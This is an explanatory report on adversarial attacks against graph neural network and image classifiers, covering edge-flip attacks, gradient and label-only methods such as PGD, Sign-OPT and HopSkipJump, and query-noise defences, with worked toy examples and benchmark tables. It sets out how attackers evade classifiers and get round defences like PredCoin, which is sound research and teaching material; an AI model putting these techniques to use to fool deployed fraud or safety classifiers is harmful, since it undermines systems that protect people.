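# Adversarial robustness of graph neural network classifiers

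## Graph classifiers and what counts as an attack on one

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join some pairs of them. A graph can represent people and their friendships, atoms and the bonds between them, or scientific papers and their citations. A GNN classifier labels either single nodes (this account is fraudulent) or whole graphs (this molecule is toxic). Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which those labels stay the same when someone makes small changes to the graph to cause a wrong label.

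Many people have reason to attack a graph classifier. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of credit scoring. A model can learn from the data that a user with many high-credit contacts probably has high credit too, and a criminal can exploit this by adding contacts on Facebook or LinkedIn at almost no cost. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), published shortly before, was the first study of such attacks and found that a few changes to edges and features sharply reduced accuracy. Studying attacks is also useful when there is no human opponent. Günnemann points out in the 2022 book *Graph Neural Networks* that networks of gene interactions often contain spurious edges, so a search for the worst possible change also shows how badly ordinary errors could mislead a model.

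### From a graph to a label

An adjacency matrix A stores the graph's edges. It has one row and one column for every node, and the entry A(u,v) is 1 if an edge joins u and v, and 0 otherwise. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describe it. For example, Cora is a small citation network often used in this literature. The version used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) has 2,708 papers as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges, 1,433 word features per paper and seven classes. Kipf and Welling used the labels of only 20 papers per class for training.

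Most GNNs work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme. In each round, or layer, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and uses the total to update its representation, the list of numbers that stands for it inside the network. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is one of the eight. For each node v, a layer of it computes

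h′(v) = ReLU( W · Σ h(u) / √(d(u) · d(v)) )

The sum runs over v and all its neighbours. Here h(u) is the current representation of node u (in the first layer, its features), d(u) is the number of u's neighbours plus one, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. W is a weight matrix learned in training and shared by all nodes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write the layer more simply, with a plain mean over the node and its neighbours in place of the weighted sum.

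Kipf and Welling mostly used two layers, so their model's prediction for a paper depends on the words in papers up to two citations away. The last layer gives each node one score per class, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

To label a whole graph, the network also needs a readout, a function that combines the final representations of all the nodes into one vector. Gilmer and colleagues require the readout to ignore the order of the nodes, so that a molecule gets the same answer however its atoms are numbered. Some readouts merge nodes into clusters in stages, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a review, reports that a plain sum or mean is hard to beat on many benchmarks. An attacker has more edges to choose from when targeting the label of a whole graph, because any edge can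 contribute to it, whereas the label of a single node depends only on what lies within a few steps of that node.

The usual measure of how close a prediction is to going wrong is its margin, which Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, define for a node v as

margin(v) = score of the true class − highest score of any other class

The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, so for a correctly classified node it lies where the margin crosses zero. An image can be arbitrarily close to this boundary, but graphs are discrete, and the boundary usually falls between two graphs that differ by a single edge flip (one edge added or deleted).

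### The terms of an attack

*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines an attack as the smallest change to the graph that alters the model's prediction. Zügner and colleagues instead fix a budget, the largest number of changes the attacker may make, and look for the permitted graph on which the target's margin is lowest. Either version is easy to translate into the other. If the smallest successful attack takes three changes, the prediction can be changed with a budget of three but not two.

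An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data before training and so changes the resulting model. Poisoning attacks are usually harder to compute because, in principle, the attacker has to train a new model on each candidate graph to measure its effect. The rest of this report is mainly about evasion.

A targeted attack (Günnemann prefers "local") tries to change the label the classifier gives one particular node, and the attacker can choose different changes for each target. A global attack has to lower accuracy over a whole set of nodes with one changed graph. Zügner and colleagues also distinguish the target from the nodes that the attacker controls. They call an attack direct if the attacker controls only the target, and an influencer attack if the attacker can't control the target and has to manipulate other nodes instead. Their example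 of an influencer attack is a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change how another is classified.

For edges, the budget condition is

Σ |A(u,v) − A′(u,v)| ≤ Δ

where A′ is the changed matrix and the sum counts each pair of nodes once. The left-hand side is simply the number of flips. Even Δ = 1 can do damage. Ngo and colleagues gave seven attack methods one change for each of 50 test papers that a GCN had classified correctly on Cora. The strongest method in the evasion setting got 32% of them misclassified, and a crude baseline that looks only at the nodes' degrees (their numbers of neighbours) and features managed 13%. They had picked the 50 as a mix of easy and hard targets, so 32% isn't the rate for a random paper.

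For global attacks, researchers often state the budget as a share of the edges, but even a small share can allow a lot of damage. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) calculate that 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, is 798 changes. The average node has 5.68 neighbours, so this is enough to disconnect about 140 average nodes from the graph. They therefore add a local budget, which caps the changes at each node. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) mention a similar cap that prevents any node's degree from growing by more than half. Dai and colleagues also restrict changes to nodes that are already near each other in the graph, because a person who befriends strangers with no friends in common looks suspicious.

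Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A score-based attacker can only submit graphs and see the model's confidence, and a label-only attacker sees only the predicted class. Dai and colleagues rank the three in that order, and below them they put an attacker who may query the model on some graphs but has to attack others. An attacker who can't query the model at all may still train a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that whatever fools it also fools the original. Names for this situation vary. Ngo and colleagues call it grey-box if the attacker has the training data and labels, while *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) calls much the same attacker black-box.

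Günnemann prefers to judge a model with white-box tests, which give the attacker full information, because a model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less. Ngo and colleagues call full access a strong and often unrealistic assumption. The choice of test depends on whether one wants to know the worst damage an attack could do or what a fraudster outside the company could do.

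Whether an attack counts as evasion or poisoning also depends on whether the test nodes were present during training. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes without their labels, while in the inductive setting it leaves them out. Graph classification is normally inductive, as when a model labels a new molecule. Node classification on Cora is traditionally transductive, which fits poorly with evasion, as Zügner and colleagues noted in 2018. If the test nodes take part in training, an attacker who changes them also changes the training data. One should then retrain the model on the changed graph, which makes the attack poisoning.

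Gosch and colleagues found a worse problem, which arises even when evaluators keep the trained model fixed. A defence can store the clean training graph and swap it back in whenever somebody submits a changed version. Accuracy doesn't suffer and no attack works, but the model hasn't learned to resist attacks on new data. The researchers also got a real network to behave in nearly this way by training it on attacked graphs, with labels that an earlier model had predicted for the test nodes from the clean graph. Its accuracy on Cora hardly changed under severe attack because it had memorised which features went with which label. Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the test nodes out of training. The 2026 benchmark of Ngo and colleagues is still transductive, meaning that the test nodes are present during training, even in its evasion tests.

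### What makes graphs different from images

Many ideas in this field come from attacks on image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker on a graph has to choose a combination of edges to add or remove, and the gradient, which describes the effect of infinitesimal changes, is only an indirect guide. Cora's 2,708 nodes form 2,708 × 2,707 / 2 = 3,665,278 pairs, and each pair is a possible flip. Only about one pair in 675 has an edge, so nearly all the possible flips are additions. There are roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose three flips. An attacker who wants to change the predicted label of one paper, and who touches only that paper's own links, still has 2,707 possible flips and 3.3 billion sets of three.

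The effects of individual flips don't simply add up, either. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that two flips that each lower the model's loss (its measure of error) can raise it when made together, and that this is common.

Nodes also depend on one another, unlike separate photographs, where altering one does not change a trained classifier's prediction for another. Flipping the edge between u and v in a two-layer GCN changes the representations of u and v, and then those of their neighbours. The effect reaches one step further because d(u) and d(v) appear in every message that u and v send. Before running their experiments, Zügner and colleagues thought this dependence might make labels steadier, since each rests on many nodes, or might let one bad node corrupt many labels.

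With a picture, the natural test of a small change is whether a person still sees the same thing. Nobody can look at a drawing of 2,708 nodes and tell whether someone has tampered with it. Budgets are a stand-in for that missing judgement. Zügner and colleagues add a statistical check, and accept only changes after which the distribution of degrees could plausibly have come from the same power law as before. (Whether the changed graph still deserves its old label is a separate matter, and neither a budget nor this check settles it.)

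### A classifier small enough to attack by hand

We will use a toy classifier to try out attacks later. It has a single layer, in the mean form that Xu and colleagues use, but without the weights and the ReLU. It averages the features of a node and its neighbours, and assigns the node to class A if the mean is at least 0 and to class B otherwise. The target node has feature 1, and its three neighbours have features 1, 1 and −1. The mean is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, so the classifier assigns the target to class A, which we take to be correct.

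Five other nodes, three with feature −1 and two with feature 1, have no edge to the target. The attacker may flip any edge between the target and another node, so there are eight possible flips. Edges among the other nodes don't affect the target because there is only one layer. If class A's score is the mean and class B's score is always 0, the margin equals the mean.

The sum always has the same sign as the mean and is easier to follow. It starts at 2, and each flip changes it by exactly 1. It falls if the attacker connects a −1 node or disconnects a neighbour with feature 1, and rises otherwise. A mean of 0 still counts as class A, so the label changes only if the sum falls to −1 or lower. That takes at least three flips, and several three-flip attacks succeed.

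| Flips | Nodes in the mean | Sum | Mean | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | A |
| Add one −1 node | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | A |
| Delete one neighbour with feature 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | A |
| Add two −1 nodes | 6 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Delete both neighbours with feature 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Add three −1 nodes | 7 | −1 | −0.14 | B |
| Add two −1 nodes, delete one neighbour with feature 1 | 5 | −1 | −0.20 | B |
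| Add one −1 node, delete both neighbours with feature 1 | 3 | −1 | −0.33 | B |

Five of the eight flips lower the sum, and any three of those five make a successful attack, so 10 of the 56 possible sets of three flips succeed. How hard they are to find depends on which model outputs the attacker can see. A score-based attacker who connects the three −1 nodes one after another sees the score go from 0.5 to 0.2, 0 and then −0.14, and knows from the first flip that it is moving in the right direction. If a label-only attacker makes the same flips, the label stays A until the third flip changes it to B.

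## Gradient and decision-boundary attacks on image classifiers, 2014 to 2026

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour. Unlike the edges of a graph, these numbers can change by tiny amounts, so an attack can move gradually towards a wrong answer. Some attacks need the model's gradient, while others need only the labels it outputs.

The size of a change to an image depends on the distance measure. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference between corresponding pixel values. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

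A classifier with two inputs, x and y, can show how the attacks work. It assigns a point to class B if x + 2y is at least 2 and to class A otherwise, so its decision boundary is the line x + 2y = 2. The original "image" is the origin, which belongs to class A. The margin, 2 − x − 2y, is 2 at the origin and 0 on the line.

### Following the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It changes an image p in a single step:

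p′ = p + ε · sign(∇L(p))

L is the model's loss for the correct class, and the gradient ∇L(p) lists how fast the loss grows as each number in the image grows. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, up or down, and ε is the ℓ∞ limit. In the example, if the loss is the negative of the margin, its gradient is (1, 2) and the signs are (1, 1). The attack moves the origin to (ε, ε), where the margin is 2 − 3ε, so the label changes once ε reaches 2/3. No smaller ℓ∞ change would alter the label. In straight-line distance, however, (0.67, 0.67) is 0.943 from the origin and the nearest point of the boundary, (0.4, 0.8), is only 0.894 away, so the best attack depends on which distance is used.

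The boundaries of real networks curve, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed as an attack in 2017, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

p(t+1) = Π( p(t) + α · sign(∇L(p(t))) )

The projection Π moves any point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. With α = 0.25 and a limit of 0.7, the example goes from the origin to (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). The next step would lead to (0.75, 0.75), and the projection cuts this back to (0.7, 0.7), which is in class B. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, describe FGSM as the special case of PGD with one step and an ℓ∞ limit. (Graph researchers later adapted PGD to edges.)

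Carlini and Wagner published an attack in 2017 that sets no limit in advance. The attacker looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

distance(p, p′) + c · max( margin(p′), −κ )

The margin here uses the network's scores before the softmax function. The maximum is the Carlini-Wagner loss. It falls as the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by κ. The constant c sets the weight of this loss relative to the distance, and can determine whether the attack succeeds. In the example, with κ = 0 and the squared ℓ2 distance, setting c = 0.4 puts the minimum at (0.2, 0.4), which is still in class A, so the attack fails. Any c of at least 0.8 puts the minimum at (0.4, 0.8), the nearest boundary point. Because the right value varies from image to image, Cheng and colleagues ran a binary search for c on each image when they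 used this attack as their white-box reference.

All three attacks require a model with a gradient that the attacker can compute. FGSM uses one gradient, PGD uses one per step, and the Carlini-Wagner attack uses one per step for each value of c. A score-based attacker can instead change the image slightly and observe how the scores change. An attacker who sees only labels, as in the graph example, usually learns nothing from a small change because the label stays the same. At (0.01, 0), for instance, it is still A.

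### A random walk with rejection

Labels carry information only where they change, so a label-only attacker has to work at the boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge showed how in 2017 with their Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, usually one that looks nothing like the original, and brings it closer:

1. Draw a random change and add a small move towards the original image.
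2. Query the model on the result.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise reject it and draw again.

Suppose the current point in the example is (0, 1.1), which is in class B at a distance of 1.1 from the origin. The attacker proposes (0.2, 0.95), which is still in class B because x + 2y is 2.1, and the distance drops to 0.97. The next proposal, (0.1, 0.9), is even closer, but x + 2y is only 1.9, so the label is A and the attacker goes back to (0.2, 0.95).

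The walk needs no gradient or score, but it takes a great many queries because each proposal is a guess that makes almost no use of earlier query results.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng and colleagues replaced the walk with an ordinary minimisation problem. They stopped searching for an image and searched for a direction θ, and they defined

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which the label of p + λ · θ/‖θ‖ differs from that of p

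where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. In other words, g(θ) is how far one has to travel from the original image in direction θ before the label changes. In the example g is 2 along the first axis, where the path meets the boundary at (2, 0), and 1 along the second. It is 0.943 along the diagonal. The best direction is (1, 2), at right angles to the line, where g = 2/√5 ≈ 0.894. In a direction such as (−1, 0) the label never changes and g is infinite.

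The label jumps from A to B, but g is a real number that usually changes only slightly when the direction θ changes slightly, so an attacker can improve θ step by step. An attacker who doesn't know the model has no formula for g and must get every value by querying the model.

To measure g in a new direction, the attacker steps outwards at equal intervals until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. Along the second axis with steps of 0.3, the queries at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 return A and the one at 1.2 returns B. Nine halvings, at one query each, then narrow this interval from a width of 0.3 to less than 0.001, so finding g(0, 1) = 1 takes 13 queries in total. In general, narrowing an interval of width w to a tolerance τ takes log₂(w/τ) queries, rounded up.

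The attacker then needs to know which way to turn. Cheng and colleagues add a small multiple β of a random vector u to the direction, measure g again, and estimate the gradient of g as

[ g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ] / β · u

Suppose β is 0.1 and u is (1, 0). The new direction is (0.1, 1), where g is 0.957. The attacker can start measuring this from the old value of 1. The first query, at a distance of 1, returns B. The attacker then shortens the distance by 1% at a time until the label returns to A, which takes five more queries, and locates the boundary to within 0.001 with six halvings, for a total of 12 queries. The estimate is about (−0.43, 0), so g falls as θ turns towards the first axis. Moving against the estimate with a step size of 1 gives the direction (0.43, 1), where g is 0.896, almost its minimum.

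A real image has thousands of dimensions, and a single random vector gives little information about the gradient, so Cheng and colleagues average the estimates from 20 vectors. At 12 queries per vector, one step would take 240 queries, plus any used to choose the step size.

They compared their attack with Boundary Attack on 100 images from each of three datasets. Both attacks eventually found a misclassified image every time, so they were compared on how close that image was to the original. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the new attack reached an average ℓ2 distance of 1.05 after about 52,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at 1.11 after 143,000. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the new attack reached 3.11 after 237,000 queries and Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after 261,000. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack reached 1.94 on ImageNet. But when the attacker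 had to reach one particular wrong class on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Boundary Attack ended slightly closer to the original.

### Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump

Most of the method's queries go to measuring g precisely for directions the attacker will discard. Sign-OPT, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2019, avoids this by finding out only whether g goes up or down. The attacker moves the old distance, g(θ), in the new direction and makes one query. If the label is wrong there, the boundary must be closer in that direction and the sign is −1; otherwise it is +1. The attacker multiplies each random vector by its sign and adds up the results.

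In the example, the old distance is 1 and the new direction is (0.1, 1), which leads to the point (0.0995, 0.995). There x + 2y is 2.09, the label is B, and the sign is −1. One query is enough to show that θ should turn towards the first axis, whereas the full measurement took 12 queries, but it doesn't show how fast g falls.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, worked out what this loses. They measure accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. For q random vectors at right angles to one another in d dimensions, the expected cosine is

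√q · Γ(d/2) / ( √π · Γ((d+1)/2) ) ≈ √( 2q / (πd) )

where Γ is the gamma function. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so 200 queries give an expected cosine of about 0.20. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528, and the same 200 queries give 0.03. Each step on a large image therefore goes in a direction that is nearly unrelated to the best one, and the attack makes progress only because it takes many steps.

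HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020), also relies on signs but estimates a different gradient. Where Sign-OPT turns a ray that starts at the original image, HopSkipJump stands at a point b on the boundary and estimates which way the boundary faces. It repeats three steps:

1. Run a binary search between a misclassified image and the original to find a point b on the boundary.
2. Query the model at n random points around b and estimate the direction that leads most directly into the wrong class.
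3. Move in that direction, with a shorter step if the label turns out to be right again, and return to the first step.

The estimate is

(1/n) · Σ φ(b + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the point and −1 if it classifies it correctly. Suppose b is (0, 1), δ is 0.1, and the four directions are right, left, up and down. The points to the right and above are in class B, and the other two are in class A. The estimate is (0.5, 0.5), which is about 18 degrees off the true direction (1, 2). Moving 0.5 in the estimated direction and then searching back towards the origin reduces the distance to the origin from 1 to 0.914.

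More probes would correct the angle. According to *PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021), the HopSkipJump paper proved that the expected estimate points in exactly the right direction as δ shrinks to zero, provided that b lies on the boundary. If b were well inside class A, all four probes would return −1 and the estimate would be (0, 0).

### How far a query budget goes

Early papers allowed tens or hundreds of thousands of queries per image, and a commercial service might notice or charge for that many. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks at 1,000 queries. The figures below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and an attack succeeds if it changes the label to any other class within the ℓ2 limit.

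| Attack | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 8.5% | 15.4% | 27.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues (2018) | 7.6% | 15.8% | 32.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 7.0% | 14.8% | 28.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 13.7% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| Bayes attack | 20.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% |

The older methods rank differently at different limits, so a success rate means little without the limit and the budget. Shukla and colleagues developed the Bayes attack in the last row. It chooses each query using a statistical model fitted to past answers, and it searches only for changes that vary slowly across the picture, which reduces the search from 150,528 numbers to 972 or fewer. At the limit of 20, its successful attacks took 55 queries on average. It works largely because neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the slowly varying patterns with random ones, the success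 rate fell to 33%.

Ma and colleagues' 2025 attack, Prior-OPT, gets its advantage from surrogate models. The attacker computes a gradient on a surrogate and treats it as a promising direction for the real target. The distance g has no usable gradient even on a surrogate, because a binary search produces it, but the gradient of the surrogate's margin at the surrogate's own boundary is proportional to the one the attacker wants. Because this direction may not suit the target, Prior-OPT uses a full binary search to measure how much g changes along it and weights the direction accordingly, while it uses only the one-query sign test for random directions.

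The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the table gives the mean ℓ2 distance of the best image found within each budget. ResNet-101 is a convolutional network, unlike the Vision Transformer (ViT).

| Target | Attack | Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Sign-OPT | None | 37.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101 | Prior-OPT | One | 18.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
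| ResNet-101 | Prior-OPT | Five | 15.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| ViT | Sign-OPT | None | 51.1 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Ma and colleagues count an attack on an image of this size as a success if the distance is below √(0.001 × 150,528) ≈ 12.3, a typical change to each number of about 3% of the full brightness range. On ResNet-101, Prior-OPT with one surrogate reduces the mean distance to 7.1 within 2,000 queries, while Sign-OPT's mean is still 21.2. This shows how much the surrogate helps, but the means don't give success rates, because a few images that are hard to attack can account for much of a mean.

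Prior-OPT's results are weaker in the ViT rows. With only a ResNet-50 as its surrogate, it ends up slightly worse than plain Sign-OPT, and it does better only when a transformer, ConViT, is added as a second surrogate, so an attacker who can guess what kind of model the target is has a large advantage. SQBA, another attack that uses ConViT, reaches a distance of 12.9 after 1,000 queries, half of Prior-OPT's, although Prior-OPT does better than SQBA later.

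*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, for AAAI 2026) adds momentum to the search, which changes how the attacker uses the gradient estimates rather than the estimates themselves. Its attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a running record of past steps and estimates the gradient at a point between that record and the current direction, roughly where the search is heading. Under standard assumptions, the gap to the best possible g then shrinks with the square of the number of steps. Xu, Cheng and colleagues report that on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 their method is more query-efficient than 13 earlier attacks. A version called PARS-OPT also uses surrogates.

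### Disturbing the answers near the boundary

Label-only attacks depend on queries close to the boundary, which ordinary users rarely send, so a defender can try to corrupt the answers to those queries and leave the rest unchanged. Guo and colleagues' PredCoin uses a second, small network that takes the model's three highest confidence scores and predicts whether the query is a probe. When the network flags a query, PredCoin returns the runner-up class instead of the top one half of the time. In the HopSkipJump example, each of the four labels is then equally likely to be either class, so the expected estimate is (0, 0).

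Against HopSkipJump with 50,000 queries, PredCoin raised the attack's median ℓ2 distance from 0.84 to 7.2 on ImageNet and from 0.094 to 0.43 on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.3 on ImageNet, where the model's accuracy was only 73% without it. The protection weakens as the attacker makes more queries, with the median distance on CIFAR-10 falling from 0.56 at 30,000 queries to 0.43 at 50,000. In the ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, models trained to resist attacks withstood HopSkipJump better than PredCoin did, although that training lowered their accuracy by 8 to 9 points.

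Guo and colleagues also attacked their own defence. An attacker who knows about the coin toss can send several copies of the same query. If the answers differ, the query must be in the zone that PredCoin disturbs. Five copies of a query in that zone all receive the same answer only one time in 16, so the attacker can locate the edge of the zone and follow it as if it were the decision boundary. Images found this way fool the model only half of the time, but PredCoin no longer stopped the attack when the attacker sent five or more copies. The researchers then replaced the coin with a fixed rule that depends on the last digit of a sum inside the network, so that identical queries get identical answers. This held up in their tests, but it reduced accuracy slightly more than the coin did.

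*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) describes a defence that adds random noise to all of a model's scores before choosing the label if the highest confidence is below a threshold. Aithal and Li tested it on 100 ImageNet images against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class. With a threshold of 0.3 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the success rates of Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump fell from 100% to 0%, and the models lost about one percentage point of accuracy. With a threshold of 0.1, HopSkipJump still succeeded 34% of the time.

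Attackers who accept any wrong class are harder to stop. At the threshold of 0.3, a score-based attack called SimBA still succeeded on 96% of the images, and the threshold had to go up to 0.4 to defeat it. Square Attack, also score-based, still succeeded on 30% at 0.4. One likely reason is that confidence needn't be low at the boundary between two classes. If the model gives 0.49 to each of two classes, the image is right on the boundary and well above either threshold. The HopSkipJump paper had suggested answering "unknown" to low-confidence queries, but Guo and colleagues report that this too works only against attackers who want a particular class.

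Aithal and Li also tried stronger attackers, but varied only the query budget and step size. An attacker who repeats the same query is more worrying, because the noise is random with a mean of zero. The class with the highest true score is therefore still returned more often than any other, and a majority vote over enough repeats should recover it.

Neither defence moves the decision boundary, so the same images are still misclassified. An attacker may still find them by other means, for example by attacking a surrogate model and submitting only the finished image.

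### What the attacks assume about their inputs

Every method in this section requires that the attacker can make arbitrarily small changes to the input. A binary search needs a valid input halfway between any two others, and HopSkipJump's probes need a small δ. The attack by Cheng and colleagues works even when the model's output is discontinuous. They used it on gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine the results of many yes-or-no tests, such as whether a given pixel is brighter than some value. Such a model has no gradient to follow, so even a white-box attacker can't use PGD on it. But its inputs can vary continuously, so an attacker can still move along a ray and find where the label changes. On MNIST, about 32,000 queries reduced the average ℓ2 distance to 0.55 for a tree model with 98% accuracy. A graph attacker can't submit 0.4 of an edge as a query, so the graph version of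 g needs a rule for turning fractions into whole edges.

The attacks also assume that images separated by a small ℓ2 distance look alike, which is usually true. This distance weights every pixel equally, which is reasonable for images. Equal weighting would make less sense for the edges of a graph, because removing a node's only edge would count the same as removing one of its thousand edges.

Finally, the boundary has to be fairly smooth at close range, so that what the attacker learns in one direction holds for nearby directions. Cheng and colleagues prove that the number of steps their search needs grows at most in proportion to the number of dimensions, but only if the gradient of g changes gradually. If g only has a limited slope, the bound grows with the square of the number of dimensions. In either case, the search can stop at a direction that is better than its neighbours but worse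 than one further away. It can also miss a region of class B that is thinner than the steps the attacker first takes outwards, because every query may fall on either side of it.

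## Gradient attacks move to edges, 2018 to 2021

Most white-box attacks on graphs treat edges as numbers between 0 and 1 so that an attacker with a copy of the model can compute a gradient. The attacker uses the gradient to find promising edges to add or remove, then submits a graph that has only whole edges, since the classifier doesn't accept fractional ones. The attacks differ mainly in how they get from the gradient back to whole edges.

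### The gradient for an absent edge

Message passing sums over a node's neighbours, so a pair of nodes with no edge between them doesn't appear in the formula and has no gradient. Dai and colleagues rewrote the sum so that every node receives a message from every other node, multiplied by a coefficient α(u,v) that is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The network's output stays the same, but the attacker can now compute how the loss would change if the coefficient for any pair moved slightly away from 0 or 1.

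In the toy classifier from the start of this report, the target has feature 1 and the score is the mean over the target and its neighbours. With coefficients, it becomes

mean = ( 1 + Σ α(u) · x(u) ) / ( 1 + Σ α(u) )

where the sums run over all eight other nodes and x(u) is the feature of node u. Its derivative is

∂mean/∂α(u) = ( x(u) − mean ) / n

where n is the number of nodes currently in the mean. At the start the mean is 0.5 and n is 4. For an absent node with feature −1, the derivative is (−1 − 0.5)/4 = −0.375, so the gradient predicts that adding this edge will lower the mean by 0.375. For a neighbour with feature 1 it is 0.125. Deleting that neighbour moves α from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is −0.125.

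Dai and colleagues' attack, GradArgmax, repeatedly flips the edge with the largest absolute gradient until it has used up the budget. It adds an edge if the loss grows with α and deletes one if the loss falls with α. Some large gradients are useless to the attacker. For example, the toy target already has a neighbour with feature −1, whose gradient is also −0.375, but the attacker can't add an edge that already exists. The fast gradient attack (FGA), which Chen and colleagues published the same year, is also greedy, and recomputes the gradient after each flip.

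Dai and colleagues tested GradArgmax on node classification by letting it delete one edge within two steps of the target. On Cora, this reduced a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.3%. Deleting a random edge reduced it to 78.5%, and trying every permitted deletion reduced it to 70.7%, so GradArgmax found nearly all the successful attacks. It missed more of them on a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, where it reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 86.3%, compared with 85.2% for an exhaustive search.

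The gradient was much less useful for attacking whole-graph labels. Dai and colleagues trained classifiers to count the connected components of random graphs, and allowed only changes that left the true count the same. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, GradArgmax reduced the accuracy of a two-layer classifier from 92.6% to 73.9%, while random changes reduced it to 73.6%. GradArgmax beat random changes on a four-layer classifier, but a genetic algorithm that used only the model's confidence reduced accuracy far more at both depths. Dai and colleagues suspect that the readout is the cause, because it passes the gradient back to every node, so most node pairs end up with similar values and it is hard to tell which edge changes matter.

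### How large the error is

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a coefficient, but flipping an edge changes the coefficient as much as possible. The table compares the gradient's predictions for the toy classifier with the actual changes in the mean.

| Change | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Add one −1 node | −0.375 | −0.300 |
| Delete one neighbour with feature 1 | −0.125 | −0.167 |
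| Add two −1 nodes | −0.750 | −0.500 |
| Add three −1 nodes | −1.125 | −0.643 |
| Add two −1 nodes, delete one neighbour with feature 1 | −0.875 | −0.700 |

For single flips, the error arises because the gradient divides by n = 4, the number of nodes in the mean before the flip, while the true change divides by 5 after an addition and by 3 after a deletion. The gradient therefore exaggerates additions and understates deletions, which can lead the attacker to choose the wrong flip. If one of the absent nodes had feature −0.2, the gradient would predict a change of −0.175 for adding it and −0.125 for deleting a neighbour with feature 1, so the addition would look better. The true changes would be −0.14 for the addition and −0.167 for the deletion, making the deletion more effective.

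Errors grow when the attacker flips several edges at once. Based on the gradient, adding two −1 nodes should lower the mean to −0.25 and change the label to B, but the mean only falls to 0 and the label stays A. The attacker adds up the predicted effects of the individual flips, but each new neighbour reduces the weight of all the others, so the first addition lowers the mean by 0.3, the second by 0.2 and the third by 0.143. A gradient doesn't measure how one flip alters the effect of another, and the number of pairs that could interact grows quickly, from 3 among three flips to 4,950 among a hundred.

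Recomputing the gradient after every flip changes the three predictions to −0.375, −0.24 and −0.167, which are still too large but much closer. This requires one gradient computation per flip. Interactions are strongest between flips that share a node, and in a direct attack every flip shares the target node.

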